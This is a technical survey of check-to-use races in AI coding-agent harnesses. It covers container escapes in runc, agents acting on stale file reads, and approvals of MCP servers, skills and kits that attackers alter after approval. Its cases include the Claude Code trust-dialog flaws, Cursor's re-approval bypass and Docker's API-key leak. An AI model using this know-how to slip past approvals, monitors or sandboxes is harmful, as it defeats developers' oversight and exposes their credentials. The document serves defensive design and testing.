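Races are hard to test because an attack on vulnerable code often fails. Naeem and Henry built Chronos, a Linux testing tool, to remove chance from these tests. Their main example is CVE-2021-30465 in runc. Runc checked a mount's target directory, but an attacker could replace that directory with a link before the mount took place.

Each Chronos test starts from a check-use contract, which names the use under test, the path involved and the change an attacker might make after the check. The use may exercise only the authority that the check granted, and must have any security effect that the program relies on. The race window is

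W = t(resolve) − t(check)

where t(check) is the end of the check and t(resolve) is the moment the kernel looks up the path for the use. Chronos stretches this window:

1. The program makes its check as usual.
2. When the program makes the system call that uses the path, the kernel pauses the calling thread before it looks up the path.
3. A separate process makes the attacker's change, with only the permissions that a real attacker would have.
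4. Chronos releases the call and observes which object it acted on.

A real attacker can't pause the victim like this, but could get the same order of events by luck. The pause forces that order and shows what the program would then do.

For CVE-2021-30465, the median window was at most 28 microseconds. The results were as follows.

| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version, ordinary attack | 2,000 | 603 exposed the host's files; runc refused the mount in 685; the attack lost the race in 712 |
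| Vulnerable version, use held | 100 | All 100 mounts went to the attacker's target |
| Fixed version, use held | 50 | All 50 mounts went to the directory that runc had checked |

The attack succeeded in 30% of ordinary runs, even though the window lasted only 28 microseconds. An attacker can improve the odds. With 19 target containers and four processes repeatedly swapping the directory, at least one container escaped in 94 of 100 launches. The success rate depends on the attack and the machine as well as the code, so a low rate in one test is poor evidence of safety.

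If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that M attempts all fail is (1 − q)^M. At the 30% rate, ten attempts all fail about 3% of the time. Naeem and Henry measured a rate as low as 0.1% for a similar race in crun. At that rate, 1,000 attempts on vulnerable code would all fail about 37% of the time, and a tester could easily conclude that the code was safe. In the mail server Cyrus IMAP, none of 200 ordinary attempts succeeded, but all ten held attempts did.

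A refusal can mislead in the same way. The vulnerable runc refused the mount in 685 runs because the swap caused an error during its check, not because the flaw was fixed. Chronos therefore labels a version fixed only if it has positive evidence, such as a mount that reached the checked directory even though the attacker's change had completed. If it finds neither such evidence nor the flaw, it records the run as indeterminate. In one comparison, two simpler checkers that looked only at the effect wrongly labelled 800 runs of the vulnerable runc as fixed, while Chronos labelled none that way.

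These tests also exposed incomplete repairs. Naeem and Henry tested 22 fixes against the original attacks, and all of them worked. They also tested 14 fixes against variants aimed at other paths that the program still looked up by name, and two failed, one in rpm and one in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate. Debian's security tracker also listed an rpm package as fixed although it still had the flaw. In runc, the change that repaired CVE-2021-30465 reintroduced an older flaw, which went unlisted for 21 months. OpenClaw's repeated advisories fit the same pattern of developers repairing one operation and leaving a similar one vulnerable.

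Naeem and Henry tested container tools, system software and the Linux kernel, but no coding agents. A harness developer could use the same approach on Linux to test a file tool after every change. The specifications for the four main cases were 6 to 11 lines each, plus set-up scripts, and a typical test on a standard GitHub server finished in under half a second. But Chronos tests only races that someone has already described. If a later version keeps the tested operation safe but reintroduces the flaw through another operation, Chronos may still label that version fixed.

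Checking again after using the file doesn't fix a race either. Under the Chronos contract, a program that acts on the wrong object, notices and then stops is still vulnerable, because the later check can't undo the action. GitLab's *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* (2026) describes an OpenClaw race that could create files outside the permitted directory or empty existing ones. By the time a second check ran, an emptied file's contents would be gone.

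When a file is being read, a check can come after the file is opened and still prevent a leak, as long as it comes before any data reaches the attacker. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) describes a later OpenClaw repair that opens a file, verifies what it has opened and only then returns the contents to the sandbox.

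## Races between what the agent read and what it acts on

A file descriptor ensures that a harness writes to the file it checked, but another process can still change the file's contents. Coding agents are exposed to this because the model plans each edit from text it read earlier. For the browser agents that Jiang and colleagues studied, each model reply typically took 5 to 15 seconds. Even without an attacker, the developer may save a change in that time, a build script may rewrite the file, or a second agent may edit it.

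### When an action changes its target

Jiang and colleagues give a condition for when such a change becomes a flaw. Let s_c be the state when the agent observes it, and s_u the state when its action takes effect. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u ∧ Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

where ∧ means "and". The state has to change, and the same action then has to refer to something else. For example, an agent decides to click "Continue Reading", a subscription offer appears in the same place while the model is reasoning, and the click subscribes the user.

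Suppose the agent in the running example reads the source file and decides to replace line 40, which contains a faulty comparison. While the model writes the edit, the developer adds two lines at the top of the file. The edit then overwrites a different statement, which is now on line 40. If she had added the lines at the bottom, the file's state would have changed, but the edit's target would still be on line 40. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced is safer than one that gives a line number, because it still finds its target when lines move and fails if the text is gone.

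An edit can still be wrong when the agent finds the right text. Suppose an agent decides to delete a function because nothing calls it, and a second agent adds a call in another file before the deletion takes effect. The first agent deletes the text it meant to, but the program breaks because the function now has a caller.

An attacker who controls the test suite gains little by racing against an edit in the workspace, since the tests can already change the files there. The attacker gains more if the agent's next action affects something outside the workspace. For example, if the agent runs the tests, sees them pass and then commits and pushes the repair, a process left behind by the tests can change the source file just before the commit. The agent then pushes untested code with the developer's credentials. The harness can prevent this by committing first, testing that commit in a fresh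 copy and pushing the same commit. Git identifies each commit by a digest computed from its contents, so a changed file would produce a different commit.

### TOCTOU-Bench and its three defences

Rashidi found only two papers on check-to-use races for his survey, the browser study and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025). *Mind the Gap* introduces TOCTOU-Bench, which reuses tasks from AgentDojo. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks and removed those that had fewer than two tool calls or were about prompt injection. They labelled the remaining 66 by hand, counting a task as vulnerable if a later call in its reference solution relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could change in between. They found 56 vulnerable tasks. In one, the agent must find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there.

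They tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the request, for example from "check whether the file exists, then open it" to "open the file only if it exists at that moment" | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| Monitoring | GPT-4o labels pairs of tools as risky from their descriptions, and a monitor looks for those pairs in the agent's calls | It caught 25% of vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
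| Fused tools | One tool carries out both steps of a risky pair | The average window in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three together | | Vulnerable executed trajectories fell from 12% to 8% |

Rewriting a request can't add an atomic operation that the tools don't offer. A difference of two tasks could also be chance. The monitor was only slightly better than guessing. It scored 0.62 on the reference solutions and 0.57 on the agent's plans, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It judged tools only by their descriptions and didn't see the user's request or the rest of the plan.

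The plan figure counts tasks for which GPT-4o planned a risky sequence, according to the researchers' manual labels, while the trajectory figure counts risky sequences that the agent executed. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable but only 12% of trajectories were. The trajectory figure may cover only cases the monitor flagged. A monitor that catches 14% of the 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the drop from 12% to 8% means about three fewer flagged tasks, and most of the vulnerable tasks were never counted.

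The labels record only that a change could have mattered, so neither figure measures harm. The figures also don't show how often coding agents act on outdated text, because none of the tasks involves coding.

The fused tools produced the largest improvement, but their 0.07-second window is still about 2,500 times as long as the one Naeem and Henry exploited in runc. Fusing two calls shortens the window but does not make the operation atomic. That may be enough for Slack, where an attacker has to time a change over the internet, but it protects a developer's computer much less, because a hostile process there can try thousands of times a second.

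In the published logs, the monitor substitutes the fused tool after the model has written its reply to Alice. The tool then reads the list of channels again and sends that reply. Unless the tool compares the new list with the old one, the agent is still acting on what it read earlier.

### Validation before execution

Jiang and colleagues built DYNWEB, a benchmark that changes web pages while agents are using them. It has nine artificial pages, and they added five cases on real websites such as eBay and Google Sheets. They tested ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

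| Change during planning | Example | Agents that failed | Comparable case in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | An advertisement pushes the chosen item out of its place | 7 of 10 | Lines move under an edit that gives a line number |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy it for under $600 | 10 of 10 | Another file changes, and the edit no longer makes sense |
| Expiry | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 | A short-lived token expires before the agent pushes |

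The seven agents that click at screen coordinates failed every case. The other three, which select page elements by identity, resisted all five layout changes but failed the remaining nine cases. One of the seven, Midscene, reads the page's structure but did no better than agents that see only screenshots. In these cases, how an agent selects its target therefore matters more than how it reads the page.

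These failure rates don't apply to everyday browsing, because the artificial pages change on a fixed schedule to produce the race. In two of the real cases, the agent also fails if it reports a share or Bitcoin price that has since changed, which would happen to any slow reader.

Jiang and colleagues' defence uses the browser's monitoring features to record changes to the page while the model is planning. Just before the agent acts, the harness checks the record. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers added this defence to a sample application from OpenAI, one of the agents that had failed every test, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the defence, every case produced at least one failure, and with it none did. Adding a warning about page changes to the model's instructions made no difference. The checks added less than 0.05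 seconds per step.

About 0.13 seconds pass between the last check and the action. The researchers attacked this gap with a page that changed at either a fixed or a random time. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with the fixed time and 3 of 1,000 with the random time. The model took between 10 and 15 seconds to finish, and the attacker had to guess when. If finishing times are spread evenly over that range, a single change has at most a 2.6% chance (0.13/5) of landing in the gap.

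An attacker on the developer's machine may not have to guess the timing, because Linux can notify a process when another one opens a file. A hostile program that can read the source file may therefore learn when the harness makes its final check, so the low success rate in the browser doesn't carry over to code. A harness can still use the same method, which is to note what the agent saw, check for changes immediately before acting, and cancel the action if it finds any.

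Browsers have no general way to combine the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding one. The agent would submit an action with a digest of the relevant part of the page, and the browser would act only if the digest still matched. A harness can build something similar for files because it controls its own file tools.

### A version check on edits

In its simplest form, a version check has four steps.

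1. When the agent reads a file, the harness computes a digest of the contents and stores it.
2. When the model requests an edit, the harness reads the file again and computes a new digest.
3. If the two digests match, the harness writes the edited file and stores its digest.
4. If they differ, the harness refuses the edit and sends the model the current contents.

If the developer saves a change while the model is planning, step 4 protects her work. But another process can still write to the file between steps 2 and 3.

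| Moment | Harness | Another process | File on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the file and stores its digest | | Version A |
| 2 | Checks the digest, which matches | | Version A |
| 3 | | Saves a change | Version B |
| 4 | Writes an edit based on version A | | Version C, without the change in B |

A lock closes this gap if every program that writes the file respects it. On Linux, ordinary file locks are voluntary, and many editors and formatters ignore them. Moving the finished file into place in one atomic step doesn't help, because the move replaces version B without comparing digests. To close the gap completely, one component has to both compare and replace the file, and all writers have to go through it. Git servers work this way. A push includes the commit that the branch should currently point to, and the server rejects the push if the branch has moved.

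Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or granting a role. When they forced a harmful change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check at all. When the database made the check as part of the write, none of 3,520 decisions led to an unsafe write. In tests with natural timing, the separate check let through at most 0.2%, but only because harmful changes rarely happened to fall in the gap, as with the container races.

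The harness should store the version itself. In the study, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model had to state which version it had read, compared with none when the harness kept the record. The database numbered its versions, so a model that wrote 18 instead of 17 could match the version that a harmful change had just created. Phi-4-mini, a small model, misstated the version number in 43.7% of its proposals. A model is far less likely to produce a matching digest by accident, but the harness should still record the digest itself.

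### How strict the check should be

A version check refuses an edit if the file has changed at all since the agent read it, even if the only change is a new comment at the other end of the file. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a condition check, which examines only the facts that the action depends on. When a change didn't affect the action's safety, the version check blocked 80% of actions and the condition check blocked none. Overall, 38.1% of operations finished safely with the version check and 74.4% with the condition check.

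The condition check protects only against hazards its author anticipated. The researchers added five hazards that its conditions didn't mention, and it missed all five. The version check caught three but missed two that involved records stored elsewhere, such as a new reference to an item the agent was about to delete. Similarly, a digest of an edited file can't reveal that a function in it has gained a caller in another file.

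The harness could compare digests of every file the agent has read, although that leads to more refusals. Comparing only the latest Git commit isn't enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two agents can start from the same commit and have different uncommitted edits, and warns that hashing every file in a large repository for each query may take too much computation.

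The harness's message after it blocks an action also affects whether the agent retries. In cases where no retry was safe, agents retried after 48.2% of blocks when the message said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 26.6% when the message included the current data, to 5.2% when it also explained that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. The agents used small open models, so larger ones may respond better to a vague message. A coding harness can easily return the current text and a list of what changed.

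### What coding agents check

Text editors have long had a simple version of this protection. *Buffer Modification Time*, a section of the GNU Emacs manual, describes a function that compares a file's modification time with the time Emacs recorded when it last opened or saved the file. Some coding tools do the same for agents. *agent-code-lib 0.9.5*, an open-source library, rejects an edit if the file's modification time has changed since the agent read it. *Fix stale edits (#42895)*, a change to the Zed code editor, adds a similar check to the agent's edit tool.

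According to finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, Claude Code used to check twice whether a file had changed since the agent read it. The first check came before the approval prompt, so that the user wouldn't review an edit that was bound to fail. The second came after approval, just before the write, because the user might have taken minutes to answer. Both checks compared modification times. If the time had changed and the agent had read the whole file, they also compared the contents, because antivirus and cloud-sync programs can change a file's timestamp without changing its text.

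The analysis calls the second check and the write atomic because Claude Code starts no other task of its own between them. Another program on the computer could still change the file between the two steps, so the short gap shown in the table above remained.

Claude Code later relaxed its rule in version 2.1.208, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Before then, the Edit tool refused any file that had changed since the agent last read it. It now accepts the edit if the text to be replaced still appears exactly once, or if the agent has asked to replace every occurrence. Claude Code must also be able to read the file without a permission prompt. The edit result includes a notice that the file contains other changes, so that the model rereads the file before making edits that depend on them.

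This replaces a version check with a condition check, with the same trade-off that Zheng and colleagues found. An agent no longer has to start again because a formatter changed a different function. Matching the current text, which Anthropic says "keeps this safe", confirms that the target is still there, but the reason for the edit may no longer hold. If the developer has already fixed the failing test by changing a function above the faulty comparison, the comparison still matches and the agent's repair may break the test again. The note about other changes arrives only after the edit.

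The Write tool carries more risk because it replaces a whole file and has no old text to match. Since version 2.1.228, newer models can use it to overwrite most existing files that they haven't read in the session, if reading them wouldn't require a permission prompt. Shell commands can also change files without going through either tool. A developer who works alongside an agent can reduce these risks by committing her own changes often or giving the agent its own copy of the project.

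### Several agents in one project

Newer studies test races between coding agents, but they create the conflicts deliberately, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work. *Aegis OS* (2026) had three agents edit the same Rust program. When they wrote directly to a shared file, the last one overwrote the others' work, and only one of three features survived. In ten trials where agents changed the same line, direct writing detected none of the conflicts, while the Aegis system, which gives each agent an isolated copy and checks for conflicts when merging, detected all ten.

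In ten further trials, agents edited different lines, and their edits merged cleanly but produced a program that wouldn't compile. Aegis caught all ten of these too, by running a verification command in a sandbox before changing the original files. The trials compared Aegis with unprotected agents, so they don't show whether it is better than a version check. A digest would also have detected the lost updates, but the later agents would have had to redo their edits.

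*MPAC* (2026) demonstrates that approach with two Claude agents repairing a small web application. Each agent submits its changes with digests of the files it started from. When one agent's changes arrived after the other had altered the same files, the coordinator rejected them as outdated. This was a worked example and did not measure how often the check helps.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, which also covers files that an agent read but didn't edit. It gives each file a version number and compares everything the agent has read with the current workspace before applying a write. If it refuses the write, it returns the file's current contents, what changed since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, because two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's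 edits. STORM checks only writes that go through it, so it would miss changes that a formatter or test suite makes directly.

Merging every edit automatically avoids refusals, but it can produce code that makes no sense. *CodeCRDT* (2025) always merges simultaneous edits into one text. In a manual inspection of 60 of its 600 runs, about 5–10% contained conflicts in meaning, such as two declarations of the same name. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which don't fit that average, so the 5–10% figure is only a rough guide. CodeCRDT runs a type checker after the merge to find such conflicts. A type checker can find a duplicate declaration, but it won't detect that two agents have each fixed the same bug in a way that undoes the other's work. Detecting that requires a test that covers the bug, run on the merged code before anyone pushes it.

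## Approvals that outlast what was approved

A user's approval can go out of date, just as an agent's copy of a file can. When a user tells a harness that she trusts a project or tool server, the harness often saves her answer and reuses it in later sessions. Security reports tend to group together three failures that need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Action before approval | The harness acts on a project's files before the user has answered | Leave the project's files alone until she answers |
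| Change after approval | The user approves one thing, and the harness later runs another under the same name | Compare it with what she approved, immediately before use |
| Approval without an end | Nothing changes, but the permission outlives the task that justified it | Tie the approval to the task or give it an expiry date |

Strictly, only a change after approval is a TOCTOU flaw, because something passes a check and then changes before it is used. Rashidi traces both changed tools and lingering permissions to authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever", but the two problems need different fixes, because comparing digests never ends a permission for something that hasn't changed, and an expiry date doesn't catch a change made before that date.

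### Acting before the user answers

When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, a dialog asks whether she trusts the files there. Several older versions acted on some of those files before she could answer.

| Flaw | What could happen before the user trusted the project | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65099 | A routine query to Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, ran plug-ins from the project | 1.0.39 |
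| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code ran code from the project | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code sent the user's API key to an address that the project chose | 2.0.65 |

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the attack worked only if the user started Claude Code in an untrusted directory. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe how they found the flaw at the security firm Check Point. A repository can list MCP servers for the harness to start, and its settings file could also mark those servers as approved. Claude Code accepted that setting and ran the servers' start-up commands before the user had answered the dialog. Since the fix, MCP servers can't start until the user approves them, even if the repository's settings mark them as approved.

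NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* describes a settings file that changed where Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code read the file and began sending requests before it showed the trust prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu found the API key in every request they captured, and the requests also seemed to contain file names and recent commit messages. Anthropic changed Claude Code to send no API requests until the user has confirmed trust.

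GitHub scored this flaw at 5.3 out of 10, while Rashidi lists a score of 7.5. GitHub's score seems too low for a team. Anthropic's API service lets colleagues share a storage area, and Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an attacker with one stolen key could read, add and delete files there, including files other people had uploaded.

### A race, or the wrong order?

Rashidi describes CVE-2025-59536 as "structurally a trust-boundary race", because the project's code could run before the check on whether the user trusted it was complete. The description has some basis, since programmers use the term "race condition" when two events happen without coordination and the result depends on which finishes first. The trust dialog and the start-up commands ran side by side, and in Check Point's test the program that the repository launched opened on top of the unanswered dialog.

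The use came before the check, when the user had not yet answered. The attacker therefore had no race window to hit, and nothing in the repository had to change.

A related flaw, CVE-2026-33068, makes the race interpretation harder to defend. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) explains that Claude Code read its permission mode from settings files, including the repository's own, before it decided whether to show the trust dialog. A repository could therefore put the user into a permissive mode without the dialog appearing, so there was no dialog for code to run ahead of.

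The repairs are better evidence than the official flaw classes, which don't settle the matter. NVD lists CVE-2025-59536 as code injection, but MITRE's record for the Cursor flaw described below also lists a type of injection, command injection, even though that flaw is a clear case of change after approval. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-59536 by delaying the actions until after the user's answer. Repeating a check or holding a file descriptor would not help a harness that acts before its first check.

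Treating these flaws as errors of order also makes them easier to test for. A harness developer can start the harness in a hostile test project, leave the dialog unanswered, and record every process it starts and every address it contacts. Unlike a race, such an error should appear on the first run. The test has to cover the whole start-up sequence. The Yarn flaw, for example, affected machines with Yarn 3.0 or above, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), so a test on a machine without Yarn would have missed it.

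### How an approved tool server changes

An MCP server can change in several places after a user has approved it.

| What changes | Who can change it | How a harness can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Launch configuration, which contains the command that starts a local server | Anyone who can edit the file, such as a contributor to the repository | Compare the command and its arguments with the approved ones |
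| Tool descriptions, which the model reads | Whoever runs the server | Compare a digest of each description with the approved one whenever the server sends it |
| The code behind the tools | Whoever runs the server or publishes its package | Compare a digest of a local program; for a remote server, the harness can't see the code |

A user can easily miss a changed tool description because no file in her project has to change. The description might be harmless when she approves the tool and include instructions for the model a week later. Rashidi observes that harnesses often check a tool when they discover it and then trust it on every later call. He cites a study that found malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, though a scan like that misses servers that add such instructions later.

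The June 2025 version of the MCP specification lets a server notify the harness when its list of tools changes, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Neither measure compares a tool's current description with the one the user approved. A malicious server can also change a description without sending a notification, so the harness has to make the comparison itself.

After a user approved a harmless MCP server in Cursor, an attacker could replace the command that launched it with a malicious one, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of this flaw (CVE-2025-54136), covers versions up to 1.2.4. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* that the attack worked because Cursor attached the approval to the server's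 name and never compared the command or its arguments. Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on July 29, 2025, 13 days after Check Point reported the flaw.

The race window here lasted from the approval until Cursor next processed the file, which could be weeks later. An attacker could wait until the approved server had become familiar, whereas attacks on runc had to hit a window of microseconds.

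The attacker needed write access to the user's branch or to files on her machine, which kept the severity score at 7.2. Cursor then ran the changed command with her full permissions each time she opened the project. Anyone with the same access could also put hostile code in the test suite, but that code would run only when she ran the tests, which she might do in a sandbox.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

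A similar mistake affected credential injection, in which a proxy outside the sandbox adds a secret to the agent's requests. Docker Sandboxes lets users install third-party kits. Dupuis's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* describes a kit as a package, in the container image format, that contains an agent's network rules, credential settings and storage.

When a developer approved a kit's use of a service such as Anthropic's, Docker recorded the destinations that could receive her key. According to Docker's CVE entry, from version 0.43.0 until the release of 0.55.0, Docker did not enforce those destinations when the proxy added the key for a third-party kit. An updated kit could keep the service's name but change the destination, so the proxy would send the developer's real key to an attacker's server. This did not break the microVM's isolation. Docker released version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026,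 the day Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs published his discovery.

Unlike Cursor, Docker had saved enough information to detect a change, but it failed to use it. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, later runs checked only whether the user had approved the service. The new version enforces separate approved destinations for API keys and for OAuth, a common method of delegated login. It treats an older approval with no destination as missing.

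Docker rated the flaw's severity at 5.6 out of 10 because an attack requires the developer to have already approved the service and then to start the modified kit. The flaw affected 13 services that shared the same code, including OpenAI and GitHub. PCQuest, a technology magazine, reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

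That is only mildly reassuring, because the evidence would be hard to find. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the logs did not show the proxy adding a key, so the request looked legitimate. It also passes on advice to replace keys if suspicious activity appears, but a developer who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version would do better to replace them anyway.

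### Skills and plugins that stay installed

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a harness loads to help the model with a particular kind of task. Suppose the developer installs one to convert an old database. She finishes the conversion, but the skill is still available six months later when she opens the company's payroll project. Her reason for approving it is gone, but a digest check would still pass because nobody has changed the skill.

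The one paper on this packaging layer in Rashidi's survey describes 17 threats across the creation, distribution, deployment and execution of skills, and checks them against five confirmed incidents. It ranks a single approval that persists indefinitely among the most serious problems, along with the lack of mandatory security review in marketplaces and of any boundary between data and instructions. The five incidents show that these threats are real, but not how often an old approval leads to harm.

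An installed skill can also change after approval if its author publishes a hostile update. An expiry date on the approval limits how long the developer is exposed to such updates, but detecting one requires comparing the skill's current contents with those approved. For a single task, PORTICO withdraws a permission when the subtask ends, which is more precise than an expiry date but requires a trusted signal that the work is finished.

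Old approvals can also apply to a project the user never approved. A vulnerability record on Intruder's tracker describes a flaw in Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 that let a new repository use its Git metadata to pass as a folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code then skipped the trust dialog and ran the new repository's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder, so each folder left on the trusted list made a successful guess more likely. Version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

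### A record of what the user approved

A harness could prevent most of these failures by saving an approval as a record with five fields: the tool t, its arguments a, a digest h of the content it will run or load, the permitted destinations d, and an expiry time e. When the agent makes a call c at time τ, the harness allows it without a new prompt only if

tool(c) = t ∧ args(c) = a ∧ H(content(c)) = h ∧ dest(c) ⊆ d ∧ τ < e

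where H computes the digest, dest(c) is the set of addresses the call may contact, and ⊆ means that all of them are in d. The egress control outside the sandbox has to enforce the destinations, because a program can contact an address that its arguments don't mention.

Suppose the developer gave both of the approvals below for 30 days, and the attacker makes a change on day 10.

| Field | Cursor's MCP server | Docker's third-party kit |
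|---|---|---|
| Tool | Same server name: match | Same kit and service: match |
| Arguments | Different command: mismatch | Same request to use the key: match |
| Content digest | Different program: mismatch | Different kit contents: mismatch |
| Destination | None approved; a connection to the attacker's server would be a mismatch | Attacker's server instead of Anthropic's: mismatch |
| Expiry | Still valid: match | Still valid: match |
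| Result | Ask again | Ask again, and don't send the key |

The names match in both cases, so an approval attached only to a name would have let both attacks through, and an expiry date alone wouldn't have stopped them on day 10. In the Docker case, checking the destination is enough to keep the key from the attacker, and it doesn't interrupt the developer when a harmless update changes only the kit's code.

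Software suppliers have already learned not to rely on names to identify components. Docker's *Defending Your Software Supply Chain* describes how a group called TeamPCP took over 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, an automated build step that many projects used by name. Docker advises developers to identify such components by a commit hash or an image digest instead, because an attacker cannot redirect either one to different contents.

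The harness must store approval records where neither the repository nor the agent can write, and create a record only after the user answers a prompt. Otherwise a project could supply its own approval, as in CVE-2025-59536. The harness must also run the same bytes it hashed, because reopening the program by path would bring back the file race.

### Files that the digest doesn't cover

An approved script can load another file that the harness never hashed. Suppose the developer in the running example approves the project's test command, and the approval record contains a digest of the script that starts the tests. The script imports a helper module from the repository. If a contributor later adds hostile code to the module, the tool, arguments, digest and destination still match the record, so the harness runs the hostile code.

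The Yarn flaw in Claude Code had the same cause. Even a seemingly harmless request for its version number made Yarn read the project's configuration and load plug-ins from it. Checking a digest of the Yarn program would not have caught this, because the installed copy could have been genuine.

Hashing everything the program might load works fairly well for a kit, whose files come in one image, provided that the kit can't download more code when it runs. It works badly for the test suite because the agent is supposed to change the project between runs. If the digest covered the whole workspace, every edit would cancel the approval, and the developer would see a prompt each time the agent ran the tests.

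A harness could instead pin the digests of files that shouldn't change, such as installed packages and the test runner, and leave out the source files the agent is repairing. A hostile change to one of those source files would then pass the check. The sandbox therefore has to limit the damage the test command can do, and the approval record can do little more than confirm which command the developer allowed.

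With a remote MCP server, the harness can fix the address, the tool descriptions and the data it is allowed to send, but it cannot confirm that the code behind the address has stayed the same since approval.

### How often to ask again

Strict comparison causes unnecessary approval prompts. Charikov and colleagues found that Cursor 1.3 prompted for approval after any change to an MCP configuration, even an added space. Comparing the parsed command and arguments instead of the file's raw text would avoid a prompt when only the layout has changed.

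Real updates are harder to handle. Suppose a developer has approved 12 servers, kits and skills, and each is updated every two weeks. Asking about every update would produce 312 prompts a year. If one update in 20 changes a command, a destination or a permission, asking only about those would produce about 16. Asking about every update could be less safe in practice because of approval fatigue, especially if each prompt shows only that something has changed.

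Whether an update needs new approval should depend on what the tool can reach. In a sandbox with no secrets and few network destinations, a hostile update has only that limited access, so the harness can reasonably accept new code and ask again only when the access grows. But any update to a local MCP server that runs with the developer's full permissions could read her SSH key. She can pin the server's version by its digest and review updates in batches, perhaps monthly. This also delays security fixes, so she needs a way to install urgent ones sooner.

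Expiry dates add prompts even when nothing has changed. Renewing all 12 approvals every month would add 144 prompts a year. She would be interrupted less if each skill were limited to the project she installed it for and approvals lapsed only after a long time without use. She would then see a new prompt when she opened the payroll project, but not during the daily work she installed the skill for.

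Fewer prompts help only if each one makes clear what the user is agreeing to. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Claude Code's original trust dialog didn't make clear that accepting it would let Claude Code run files in the folder without further confirmation. Donenfeld and Vanunu accepted it in a test project, and a hook ran immediately. Anthropic rewrote the warning. When a harness prompts again after a change, it should show the old and new command or destination side by side, so the developer can see why her earlier approval no longer applies.

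## Why isolation and permission designs are hard to compare

Published research doesn't show whether a microVM or a stricter permission system would protect a developer better, according to a July 2026 survey by Rashidi. The survey sorts 39 papers into 17 categories, with five papers on isolation and six on access control. Rashidi reports that none of these 11 papers tested its design against one of the other kind on a shared benchmark. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two kinds of control stop the same attacks, or how much protection a second control adds.

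### How far the survey holds up

Rashidi worked alone and followed citations and new search terms instead of searching exhaustively. He acknowledges he may have missed relevant comparisons. He also put each paper in a single category, which affects the counts. He classed YoloFS, which holds back an agent's file changes, as a study of fragile policies and not as an isolation design. The isolation group includes AgentBay, which lets a person take over from an agent, and DeltaBox, which makes rollback faster. Neither is mainly a defence against attacks, so it isn't surprising that nobody compared them with a permission system.

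Rashidi's claim is also wrong about one pair of designs in his collection. Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent, from the access-control group, with IsolateGPT, from the isolation group. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. When the researchers planted instructions in a database the agent consulted, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded through IsolateGPT's central planner, and none against SEAgent. Rashidi's documented check covered each paper's abstract page, and the SEAgent abstract doesn't mention this comparison.

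The exception is narrow. SEAgent's designers ran the test themselves, and IsolateGPT isolates an agent's tools from one another, so the result does not apply to a container or microVM around a coding agent's commands. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, whose study is not in Rashidi's collection, made a better comparison of isolation products by examining five on one host, but they included no permission system. The gap Rashidi describes is therefore real for the kind of sandbox a coding agent uses, though smaller than he suggests.

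### What the benchmarks can test

Rashidi proposes running both kinds of design against SandboxEscapeBench or RedCode. Neither suits the purpose as it stands.

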